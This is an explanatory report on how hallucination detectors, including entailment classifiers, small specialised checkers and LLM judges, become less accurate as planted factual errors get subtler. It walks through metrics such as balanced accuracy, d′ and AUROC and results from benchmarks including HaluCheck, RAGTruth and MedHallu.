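# How hallucination detection declines as factual errors become more subtle

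## What hallucination detectors do and how their accuracy is measured

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that reads well but is false or has no support in the material the model was working from. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026 on a document-summarisation leaderboard run by the company Vectara. A hallucination detector is a program that takes a text, with or without a source document, and judges whether the text contains a factual error.

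To learn which errors are easier to catch, researchers insert a known error, called a planted error, into a correct text, so that they know its location and type. The correct text and its otherwise identical flawed copy form a minimal pair. Researchers can then make the planted error gradually subtler and see whether detection declines. It declines steeply for some kinds of subtlety and hardly at all for others.

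### What goes in and what comes out

Take an invented source sentence about an invented bridge:

> The Harwick bridge opened in May 1931 after four years of work, and in 1987 it closed to lorries because engineers had found cracks in two of its piers.

A detector receives a document and a claim, such as "The Harwick bridge opened in 1931", and judges whether the document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small detector and a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact, defines the task as a function M(D, c) that maps a document D and a claim c to 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported). In practice, the model produces a graded score, and a threshold (0.5 by default) converts the score to a verdict. If a claim comes with several documents, only one needs to support it.

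*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of detectors and their benchmarks, distinguishes verdicts on a whole response, on separate claims within it, and on marked stretches of text. A verdict on the whole response can be derived from the marked stretches, but it does not show where the error is. Scores for different units are not comparable, even when both papers call the task hallucination detection.

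All of this is source-grounded detection, in which the detector checks a text against a document that comes with it. A closed-book detector has no document and relies only on its own knowledge. The definition of an error also tends to differ. Source-grounded detectors usually check whether the document supports the text, whereas closed-book detectors can only check whether the text is true.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compares the two criteria on short answers to quiz questions. Under the support criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under the truth criterion, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or is specific, checkable and false. Suppose the Harwick bridge opened in May 1931, and the reference answer to "When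 did the Harwick bridge open?" is "1931". The reply "In May 1931" is then a hallucination under the support criterion, because the reference does not mention May, but not under the truth criterion.

The criterion a detector is told to apply can greatly change its error rate. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check 300 answers that a person had labelled for truth. When asked whether the answers were supported, it wrongly flagged 110 correct answers and missed one flawed answer. When told not to treat missing information as contradiction, it wrongly flagged 20 correct answers and missed 13 flawed ones.

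### Three families of detector

Entailment classifiers are the oldest family of detectors in use. They come from a task called natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *TRUE* (2022) used the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis, and took the probability of entailment as the score. *SummaC* (2021) scored each sentence of a summary against each sentence of the document in the same way. These classifiers measure only whether the source supports the text, so they cannot tell whether added information that is missing from the source is true or false. In a test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a small graph of entailment relations still matched a language model at finding errors in source-grounded text.

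A specialised detector is a model, usually small, trained only to check claims against a source. The best version in *MiniCheck* has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a newer detector, with about a billion parameters, that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Frontier models, the most capable general models of their day, are far larger.

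A judge is a general language model, frontier or not, that follows a written instruction (a prompt) to act as a detector. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) gives a typical procedure. The judge reads the context, the question and the answer, and must reply with one word, "True" for hallucinated or "False" for supported. The probability that the model assigns to "True" is the score, and the researchers choose the threshold using separate data. Other judges return a yes or no, or a score from 0 to 10, and some setups ask several times and combine the replies. Judges can work closed-book, unlike entailment classifiers, which need a premise. However, *HalluScan* (2026) points out that judges inherit the tendency to hallucinate because they are language models.

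The three families have become slightly harder to tell apart in 2026. Several companies now sell "decision models", which answer any closed question with a probability instead of writing text, and Hobbs and Hinson found them in the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. Other methods, outside the three families, read the internal probabilities or activations of the model that wrote the text. They need access to that model, which a checker of finished text usually lacks.

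### What "subtle" can mean

An error can be hard to see for quite different reasons. Each flawed text below goes with the sentence about the Harwick bridge.

| What makes it subtle | Flawed text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A small change in wording | The Harwick bridge opened in May 1981 after four years of work. | One digit differs, and the date is fifty years out. |
| A small change in meaning | Lorries have had to go another way since 1987, when engineers came to suspect that two piers were cracked. | The engineers had found the cracks, not merely suspected them. |
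| No text to point at | The Harwick bridge opened in May 1931 after four years of work. (A summary for lorry drivers.) | Every word is right, but the closure is missing. |
| Evidence in several places | Work on the Harwick bridge began in 1929. | The answer is 1927, which takes the opening date and the building time together. |
| A mixture of true and false | The bridge closed to lorries in 1987 because of cracked piers and a sagging deck. | The source supports the date and the piers but not the deck. |

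A small change in wording can make a large change in meaning, and vice versa. The false date differs from the source by one character but completely changes the bridge's history. The text about suspected cracks shares few words with the source but changes only how sure the engineers were. A detector that relies on word overlap might miss the date and flag the harmless rewording around the cracks.

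The missing closure is an omission, an error that leaves out content the text should contain. Errors that add or alter content are commissions. A detector that checks a text claim by claim will miss an omission, because each claim in the text is correct.

Real errors often combine several of these. In an example from *MiniCheck*, airlines in a broadcast blame weather and labour problems for their delays, and a generated sentence adds that experts disagree. The expert in the broadcast accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. The sentence contains four separate facts, three of them correct, and finding the wrong one requires reading two speakers' remarks together. Benchmark labels seldom record this much detail. RAGTruth, a collection of annotated model outputs, divides errors into "evident" and "subtle" ones, but according to Belikova and Rykov, that label records how explicit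 an error is rather than what makes it hard to detect.

### Catches, false alarms and balanced accuracy

The detection rate, also called recall or the hit rate, is the share of flawed texts that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct texts that it flags. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

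Balanced accuracy puts the two together. It is the mean of the detection rate and the share of correct texts left unflagged:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate)

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) notes that a program that gives every text the same label scores 50% on balanced accuracy. On ordinary accuracy, a program that never flags an error scores 95% if 95 out of 100 texts are correct.

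A single figure still hides the kind of mistake. Hobbs and Hinson, who were testing their own company's system, ran two commercial decision models on the 29,320 claims of LLM-AggreFact. Each passed about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy near 78%. A detector with those two percentages exchanged would get the same score, and would be a very different thing to work with. (Hobbs and Hinson count a supported claim as the "positive" case, so their true-positive rate is not the detection rate as defined here.)

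Suppose a detector flags 90% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones, with false alarms on 10% of correct texts. Its balanced accuracy is 90% on obvious errors and 75% on subtle ones. If it were instructed to flag texts on weaker evidence, it might catch 80% of the subtle errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many correct texts it would also flag.

### Moving a threshold and separating texts better

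Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, gives a way to work this out. Imagine that the detector assigns every text a suspicion score. The scores of correct texts form one bell curve, those of flawed texts form another somewhat higher up, and the detector flags whatever lies above its threshold. How far apart the curves lie is one matter, and where the threshold sits is another. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for the case where both curves have the same width:

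d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a positive value means the detector flags less readily than it would with the threshold at the midpoint.

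For obvious errors d′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. For subtle errors it is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. If the stricter instruction moves only the threshold, both distances stay as they are, and the rest follows by arithmetic:

| Setting | False alarms | Obvious errors caught | Subtle errors caught | Balanced accuracy, obvious | Balanced accuracy, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 90% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
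| Stricter | 24% | 97% | 80% | 86% | 78% |
| Stricter still | 40% | 99% | 90% | 79% | 75% |

The stricter setting catches 80% of subtle errors but also flags about 24% of correct texts. Among 1,000 texts, 100 of which contain a subtle error, it catches 20 more errors than the looser setting and raises about 130 more false alarms. The detector's ability to tell subtle errors from correct text is the same at both settings.

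The gap between obvious and subtle errors also shrinks as the threshold moves, from 30 percentage points to 17 and then 9, although the curves stay the same. So the steepness of a decline, in percentage points, depends partly on how readily the detector flags text. The comparison is safer within a study that tests one detector, with one prompt, on obvious and subtle errors planted in the same correct texts. The false-alarm rate is then the same for both, so a lower detection rate for the subtle errors does mean that they are harder to tell from correct text. A lower detection rate does not guarantee this when the prompts, models or benchmarks differ.

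One remedy is to use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, AUROC falls from about 0.97 for obvious errors to 0.86 for subtle ones. Even with an AUROC well above chance, filtering out errors can mean losing many correct answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), using a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71 to reduce a model's error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers. A detector that returns only yes or no has no threshold to vary, so its AUROC equals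 its balanced accuracy.

Paired discrimination is the share of minimal pairs in which the detector scores the flawed text worse than the correct version. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is again chance. This test is easier because the two texts share their topic, length and style and differ only in the error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, treat paired discrimination as an upper limit on what a judge can do, because someone checking a real document does not have the correct version to compare it with.

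Fox and colleagues also recorded a threshold shift similar to the invented one. They gave a judge 156 medical texts with one wrong statement each and 144 correct texts, all under two prompts, which were identical except that one also asked whether the text was complete. None of the errors was an omission, yet with the added question detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8% and false alarms rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. AUROC stayed at about 0.80, and detection at a fixed 10% false-alarm rate was the same under both prompts. Balanced accuracy fell from about 68% to 62%.

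A detection rate can also stay the same while the threshold for flagging an error changes a lot. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five judges to review restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and attached increasingly long accounts of how each one had supposedly been checked. Detection stayed between 99% and 100% across the five judges, while the false alarm rate of the most susceptible judge rose from 58% to 96%.

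When the two bell curves have unequal widths, the simple formula for d′ gives somewhat different values as the threshold moves, even if the curves don't change. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well three small language models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. It is therefore best to treat d′ as an approximation and report it alongside AUROC or the detection rate at a fixed level of false alarms.

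A new prompt may also change more than the threshold. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that pick the better of two answers, but the same problem applies to judges that look for hallucinations. For one judge, a prompt with stricter conditions for declaring a winner cut false preferences between equally good answers from 25.8% to zero. It also cut correct choices between answers that differed by a single requirement from 94% to 50%. Such a prompt may shift the threshold, make the judge worse at telling the answers apart, or do both. The study compared only two prompts on few test cases, which was not enough to determine which had happened.

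## Errors graded from obvious to subtle by their makers

Researchers can test whether detectors miss subtler errors by planting errors, labelling each by how subtle it is, and comparing detection across the labels. The people or programs that make the errors also assign the labels, before any detector reads the text. Some labelling schemes have only two grades, such as the minor and major inaccuracies in the WikiBio-GPT3 benchmark, which Belikova and Rykov mention. Others have three to five. Detection is not always worse for errors labelled as subtler, probably because other things also affect how easy a text's errors are to find.

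### The three tiers of HaluCheck

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of correct and flawed texts. Some of the pairs are records of AI agents at work, which take many steps to check. The rest, called HaluText, is factual prose in English and Chinese, mostly passages from Wikipedia and answers from question-answering benchmarks. The test is closed-book, so a judge can use only its own knowledge.

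To choose realistic errors, Qiu and colleagues looked at where language models go wrong when they describe real people and things. Numbers and dates had the highest error rates. Based on these results, they used three kinds of planted errors: giving one entity the properties of another, altering a number, and inventing a plausible detail. Three large language models (Qwen3.5-397B, GLM-4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick) wrote the errors, with a different instruction for each tier.

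| Tier | Instruction | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Swap in an unrelated entity, or move a number or date a long way | Red Axes, an Israeli duo formed in 2010 and based in Tel Aviv, becomes a Norwegian duo formed in 1985 and based in Reykjavik. |
| Moderate | Swap in something similar from the same category, so that a reader needs outside knowledge | Tina Datta, an Indian actress in Hindi television, becomes a Bangladeshi actress in Marathi television, and two of her programmes change as well. |
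| Subtle | Swap closely related entities, move a number or date slightly, or invent a detail | In a passage on the song "There! I've Said It Again", one writer's name and two dates change, and a catalogue number and a count of weeks each move by one. The passage also cites a magazine article that has no support. |

The same three models then scored every flawed text on qualities such as fluency, naturalness and fit with the intended tier. Qiu and colleagues kept only the texts that all three scored above a threshold. They also compared the flawed and correct texts on perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict. In English, flawed texts averaged 12.1 and correct ones 11.1, while in Chinese both averaged about 16.7. Human inspectors checked 100 samples in each language and judged all of the samples and about 98% of the individual changes valid.

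These checks are good evidence that the errors are real and read naturally. They are weaker evidence that Subtle errors are harder to find than Obvious ones, because those labels come from the models that wrote and scored the texts. Qiu and colleagues did not measure how well people find the errors unaided, which they considered much more demanding than confirming a known error.

### How 14 models scored

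A judge could answer that a passage contained an error, that it contained none, or "uncertain". A right answer earned one point, "uncertain" earned half a point, and a wrong answer earned nothing, so a judge that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84% in Chinese and 85% in English. Most of the other judges scored between 50% and 70%.

| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, English | "Uncertain" replies, English | Accuracy when it decided, English |
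|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.6% | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63.4% | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.5% | 63.5% | 15.6% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.8% | 53.8% | 0.3% | 54% |

The last column follows by arithmetic from the two before it and leaves out the passages on which the model was uncertain. GPT-5 mini looks mediocre on the headline figure, but it declined to decide on more than half of the English passages and was right on 84% of the rest. (Those may have been the easier ones.)

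Half points have a stranger effect on HaluFake, a smaller part of HaluText made up of encyclopedia-style entries about things that do not exist. On the English entries, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a detection rate of 53.4% and GPT-5 mini 96.7%, although neither model judged any entry to be true. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" to 93.2% of the entries, earning half a point for each, while GPT-5 mini flagged nearly all of them outright.

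Locating an error was harder for the judges than suspecting there was one. Qiu and colleagues used F1 to score how well each judge flagged the right words. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged stretches that are errors). In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73%, GPT-5.4 43% and Qwen3-8B 25%.

Averaged over the 14 models, and again counting "uncertain" as half, the detection rates by tier were:

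| Tier | Mean detection rate |
|---|---|
| Obvious | 87.5% |
| Moderate | 76.7% |
| Subtle | 81.6% |

Obvious errors were the easiest to catch, as intended, but the models caught more Subtle passages than Moderate ones. All three rates are surprisingly high for models whose accuracy averages only about 65%. The test set is described as balanced, which suggests that half of its passages are correct. If so, the average model judged only about 48% of the correct passages to be correct and flagged or doubted the rest. Balanced accuracy would then be about 68% for Obvious errors, 62% for Moderate and 65% for Subtle. Gaps between detection rates shrink when a detector flags very readily, so models with fewer false alarms might have shown larger differences between the tiers.

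The benchmark seems to rank models sensibly overall. Qiu and colleagues also tested the 14 models on 400 texts from other collections of hallucinations, and accuracy there correlated with accuracy on HaluText at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. This supports using planted errors to compare models, but it doesn't show whether the tiers are in the right order.

### Why Moderate errors may be harder than Subtle ones

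Qiu and colleagues varied the number of errors separately from the tier. For Wikipedia passages, they set the share of sampled entities to alter at 10%, 25% or 60% and combined these settings at random with the three tiers. A passage labeled Subtle can therefore contain several small errors, while one labeled Obvious contains a single glaring error. A judge that only has to detect whether a passage contains any error gets several chances to find one in the Subtle passage.

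Random combination should spread the settings evenly over the tiers, which by itself would blur the differences between tiers without making Moderate the hardest. But a further prompt for Subtle Wikipedia passages added false details to text that already contained altered entities, which could give the Subtle tier more errors per passage. The published Subtle example has five altered details and an invented citation, while the Moderate example has four alterations and the Obvious example has three.

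A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If a judge has a chance p of noticing each error, independently of the others, its chance of noticing at least one of k errors is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the judge noticed 50% of single Obvious errors, 31% of Moderate ones and 25% of Subtle ones, it would catch about 88%, 77% and 82% of passages with three, four and six errors respectively, as in the examples. That is almost exactly HaluCheck's pattern, even though detection of single errors falls with each tier. The match shows that the explanation could work, but it proves very little, because many other values would fit equally well, three examples are no guide to the averages, and this calculation ignores false alarms.

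Qiu and colleagues do not test it. A test would need detection rates broken down by both tier and number of altered entities.

Invented details may also be easy to notice because they can sound odd. The Subtle example claims that a December 1946 magazine attributed the song's long success to its "unique modulation", which is odder than a date that is wrong by one year. The judges' corrections are consistent with this. They corrected 81.7% of the errors they had located in the Subtle tier, the highest share of any tier. Under the prompt, they were to leave the correction blank for anything invented, which is easier than supplying the right date.

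How subtle an error is depends on what text the detector is given. A closed-book judge can catch "28 weeks" in place of "29 weeks" only if it has already learned the figure. If the judge is also given the original passage, it can catch the error by comparing the two numbers, but a paraphrase that slightly overstates the original might be much harder to catch.

### Counting errors instead of grading them

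In HaluCheck the number of errors gets in the way of the scale. In another study it is the scale. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), took 100 questions with reference answers from Google's Natural Questions collection and made five versions of each answer, A0 to A4. They called for increasing factual damage at each step:

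1. A language model paraphrases the reference answer without changing its meaning. This is A0.
2. A program parses the grammar of A0 and marks the phrases that carry facts, leaving out any that share a significant word with the question.
3. A language model ranks these phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top portion, for example 80%.
4. The program divides the phrases into four groups, each with a mixture of more and less important facts.
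5. A language model replaces the first group with plausible but wrong alternatives to make A1. It then alters the second group in A1 to make A2, and so on up to A4.

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, a plain account of the work, co-author Gatti Pinheiro puts the share of altered facts in A4 at 80%. He calls the error generator TruthBench. The software package TruthEval includes both TruthBench and a scoring tool, TruthScore.

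One of the questions is who the United States won its independence from. A1 moves the adoption of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5. A2 also changes the year, to 1781, and A3 turns the federal holiday into "an unofficial event". Only A4 answers the question incorrectly, replacing British rule with Spanish rule. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some edits leave the core of an answer intact, and that the same level can damage a short answer more than a long one.

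A1 has fewer errors than A4, but each may be just as easy to see because the instruction for altering a fact is the same at every level. To check the levels, two evaluators blindly compared 80 altered answers with versions that a human expert had written for the same levels. The result was a tie in 82.5% of cases, but the evaluators' agreement with each other was close to chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

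Gharsallah and colleagues then scored all 500 answers with three kinds of metric, all of which compared each answer with its reference answer. For the first, six open-weight models acted as judges and graded the answers from 1 to 5. The second, a widely used evaluation package called RAGAS, splits an answer and its reference into single claims and checks how many match. The third, which became TruthScore, also splits the text into claims but uses an entailment classifier to check them.

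A good metric should give lower scores as the level rises, so the ideal correlation is −1. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. Kendall's tau measures how often the scores put pairs of answers in the right order.

| Method | Pearson | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Six models as judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
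| Claim splitting with an entailment classifier | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |

The methods that check claims one by one did clearly better, and model size made little difference to them. The average RAGAS score fell from 1 at A0 to about 0.2 at A4, where roughly 20% of the facts were still intact. This is partly expected, since a method that counts wrong claims should track a scale that counts wrong facts. The judges' lower correlations do not clearly show that they miss errors. One judge, Prometheus 2, did perform poorly, though. Its scores were nearly flat, and it often marked down correct answers.

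Neither correlation gives the detection rate for A1, the incorrect answer with the fewest errors and the most relevant one here. A metric can follow the scale well and still be no better than chance at telling a correct answer from a slightly wrong one. Five answers to a question form ten pairs. A metric that ordered nine pairs correctly and guessed between A0 and A1 would average a tau of −0.9 on that question, better than any of the six judges achieved overall.

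### One error in three sizes

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, put one error in each incorrect text and varied only the error's size. Every text followed a template such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", with the final number either correct or shifted by a known amount.

Their detectors were statistics computed from the internal states of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it processed the question and the prepared answer. Two, the hidden score and matrix entropy, measure how spread out the model's internal representations of the text are. The attention score measures roughly how much weight the model gives each token's own information (a token is a word or piece of a word) when it combines information across the text. None of the detectors used a source document.

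| Subject | Shift at levels 1, 2 and 3 | AUROC, hidden score | AUROC, attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1–9, 10–99, 100–999 | 0.88, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.71, 0.80, 0.86 |
| Years of historical events | 1–5, 6–20, 21–50 | 0.66, 0.66, 0.69 | 0.61, 0.70, 0.75 |
| Counting repeated words | 1, 2, 3 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.65 |

For every statistic and every subject, detection either improved or stayed the same as the error grew. This is the pattern you would expect from a severity label, and it appeared in the study that controlled other variables most tightly.

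The subject affected detection even more than the level did. With the attention score, the smallest multiplication errors were easier to detect (0.71) than the largest counting errors (0.65). Yet a product that is off by 9 is wrong by less than 1%, while a count that is off by 3 is wrong by at least a quarter, so "Level 1" does not mean the same thing in all three subjects.

When Yeats and colleagues pooled the subjects, AUROC for the attention score was only 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60 at the three levels. The scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold worked for all of them. They then compared each answer's score with the scores of the same sentence after moving its number up or down by 1, 2 or 5. This raised pooled AUROC on the smallest errors to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score, which shows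 that the model's internal states contained usable information about even these errors.

The absolute figures probably overstate detection performance somewhat. Each AUROC comes from the best-performing of the model's 32 layers, and there were only 70 history questions and 80 counting questions. Fixed sentences with a single number are also much simpler than ordinary prose.

### "Evident" and "subtle" errors in RAGTruth

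*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses natural errors, drawn from nearly 18,000 answers to questions, news summaries and business descriptions that six language models wrote from supplied material. Two annotators marked the stretches with errors in each text and sorted them into four types. They agreed on 91.8% of whole texts and 78.8% of marked stretches, and a third review dealt with large differences.

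| | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A clear clash with the source that is easy to verify, such as a wrong name or number | A change of wording that alters the intended meaning, such as a term with a different severity |
| Unsupported addition | A made-up detail with no basis in the source | An inference, opinion or common assumption that goes beyond the source |

Niu and colleagues describe the evident errors as "more severe", but severity is different from explicitness. A subtle change to a medical instruction could do far more harm than an evident mistake about a restaurant's parking.

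The boundary between evident and subtle errors is also debatable. One source in the collection recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model wrote that weeks 20 to 32 give the best pictures. This error is annotated as an "evident" contradiction, although the range 20 to 32 appears in the source and the model attached it to the wrong claim.

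In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) tested a specialised detector with about 400 million parameters on the question answers and news summaries. The detector hides each word of the text in turn and tries to match the gap to a word in the source. If no match is good enough, it flags the hidden word. The detection rates below are shares of erroneous characters, so long errors count for more than short ones.

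| Type of error | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions, both tasks | 75.8% | 82.9% |
| Unsupported additions, question answers | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Unsupported additions, summaries | 50.1% | 37.7% |
| Contradictions, both tasks | 15.8% | 18.3% |

Overall, the subtle errors were slightly easier to detect. For unsupported additions, this is because the detector did far better on question answers than on summaries, and question answers supplied 84% of the characters in subtle additions but only 68% of those in evident ones. If both groups had the evident additions' mix of tasks, the detection rate for subtle additions would have been about 74%, slightly below the 75.8% for evident ones. Subtle additions were clearly harder to detect than evident ones in summaries, but slightly easier in question answers.

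The comparison for contradictions uses only 339 characters of subtle errors (a few sentences), all in summaries, which is too little text to support a conclusion in either direction. The gap between additions and contradictions is much larger than any gap between evident and subtle errors. Yamada and Arase suggest that a contradiction usually has closely related wording in the source, so the detector finds a good match for the wrong word.

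The amount of erroneous text may also matter. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, trained another detector on RAGTruth and grouped its results by the proportion of erroneous tokens in a text. On question answers, F1 was 28% in the group with the lowest proportion and 59% in the group with the highest. Some of that rise would occur even if the detector were no better at recognising errors, because precision goes up when errors are more common. The result is therefore consistent with the amount of erroneous text affecting detection, but cannot establish that it does.

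RAGTruth also labels an error only if an annotator notices it, a limitation that planted errors avoid. *RAGTruth-Enhance*, a revised set of annotations discussed in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), differs from the original on 1,546 texts, where it marks 3,540 more erroneous stretches. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of these texts. For instance, one source reports an illness among 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". The original "subtle" class therefore lacks many errors that were subtle enough for two annotators to miss.

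### What a maker's label measures

Such a label records how far its maker intended, or judged, the wrong statement to be from the right one. The templates of Yeats and colleagues show that this distance affects detection when little else changes. It predicts detection poorly when texts with the same label differ in number of errors, subject, task or type of error. Results also vary with a closed-book detector's knowledge of the subject. A fairer test on ordinary prose would plant one error per text and use the same texts at every grade.

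Readers can set the grade instead. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), which studies AI systems that handle both images and text, gave each sample to five people with a limit of 15 seconds. An error is "obvious" if at least four of them found the wrong word, and "elusive" if no more than two did, or if three did but the median response took longer than 12 seconds. These grades measure difficulty directly, but only for people working quickly, and a language model might catch errors that a hurried person misses. *MedHallu* (2025) uses language models as the readers and grades each error by how many of them miss it.

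## Errors graded by how many models they fool

*MedHallu*, published in February 2025, grades each of 10,000 false answers to medical questions by how many language models it fools, whereas Qiu and colleagues decided in advance how subtle each planted error in their benchmark should be. All 14 detectors it tested scored lower on the hard errors than on the easy ones, but part of that decline comes from the grading method.

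### How MedHallu writes and grades an error

The questions and true answers come from PubMedQA, a collection based on the abstracts of medical papers. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, reads the question, the true answer and the relevant text from the abstract. It writes a false answer of about the same length, choosing one of four kinds of error: misreading the question, leaving out essential information, giving a wrong biological mechanism, or inventing evidence.
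2. Three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) act as graders. Each sees the question and both answers, without the abstract, and picks the answer that looks more accurate.
3. An entailment classifier checks that the false answer doesn't simply mean the same as the true one, and a Llama-3.1 model makes a second check for the same thing.
4. If the false answer fools no grader or fails the entailment check, the pipeline revises it or generates another, up to five attempts in all.
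5. An error that fools all three graders is hard, one that fools two is medium, and one that fools a single grader is easy. If every attempt fails, the pipeline keeps the candidate most similar to the true answer and labels it easy.

(One passage in *MedHallu* requires an error to fool a majority of the graders, but another accepts a single grader, and the easy tier makes sense only under the second rule.)

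In one hard example, the question is whether routine laboratory markers can distinguish between two liver diseases, alcoholic and non-alcoholic steatohepatitis. The true answer is that they can't, because the markers reflect how severe the disease is. The false answer is that they help significantly to distinguish between types of the non-alcoholic disease.

The graders compare two answers, so an error can also be hard to detect because the true answer looks unlikely. Another hard question is whether the visual loss in amblyopia ("lazy eye") is permanent. The true answer is that older people who lose sight in their good eye can recover vision in the weak one. The false answer is that the loss is permanent unless treatment starts in childhood. A model that has learned only the conventional advice would probably choose the false answer, even if it were crudely written.

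Few of the errors are meant to be small factual changes. Misreading the question accounts for 76% of the errors, and invented evidence for only 0.5%. *MedHallu* illustrates misreading with a question about whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis. The answer says that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function, which is true but irrelevant. The detection prompt counts such answers as hallucinations, so the task tests relevance as well as truth. The categories are also loose. The liver answer directly contradicts the study's finding but is labeled "misreading".

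### Scores by tier

In the main test, each detector judged one answer at a time as hallucinated or not. It judged each answer both closed-book and source-grounded, with the text from the abstract. The scores are F1, which here combines precision and recall over whole answers.

| Model | Part in building the benchmark | Closed-book F1: easy, medium, hard | F1 with the abstract: easy, medium, hard |
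|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.844, 0.758, 0.625 | 0.947, 0.880, 0.811 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A Llama-3.1 model, size not given, checked meaning | 0.679, 0.515, 0.372 | 0.880, 0.796, 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.667, 0.602, 0.556 | 0.693, 0.677, 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Wrote the errors | 0.773, 0.611, 0.483 | 0.935, 0.856, 0.769 |
| GPT-4o mini | Grader | 0.783, 0.603, 0.446 | 0.914, 0.854, 0.761 |
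| Gemma-2-9B | Grader | 0.693, 0.512, 0.347 | 0.918, 0.848, 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grader | 0.733, 0.528, 0.402 | 0.923, 0.832, 0.770 |

GPT-4o had the best closed-book F1 on the hard tier, 0.625. F1 gives no credit for leaving correct answers alone, so a program that flagged every answer would score 0.667 if half the answers were flawed, as they seem to be here. GPT-4o's lower score therefore doesn't mean it did worse than chance. Its overall F1 and precision imply that it caught about 75% of errors and flagged about 29% of correct answers. If false alarms were equally common in every tier, it caught roughly 94% of easy errors, 79% of medium ones and 59% of hard ones. When it was given the abstract, the same calculation gives almost all of the easy errors, 88% of the medium ones and 76% of the hard ones.

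F1 also explains why Qwen2.5-3B beat several larger models in the closed-book test. It scored well because it flagged many answers, although only 49.5% of those were flawed, about what random flagging would achieve. *MedHallu* nevertheless treats the result as evidence that size is not necessarily linked to detection ability.

In a further test, detectors could answer "not sure". GPT-4o then gave a verdict on only 34% of the answers, but its F1 rose modestly, from 0.737 to 0.795. With the abstract available, it gave a verdict on 95%.

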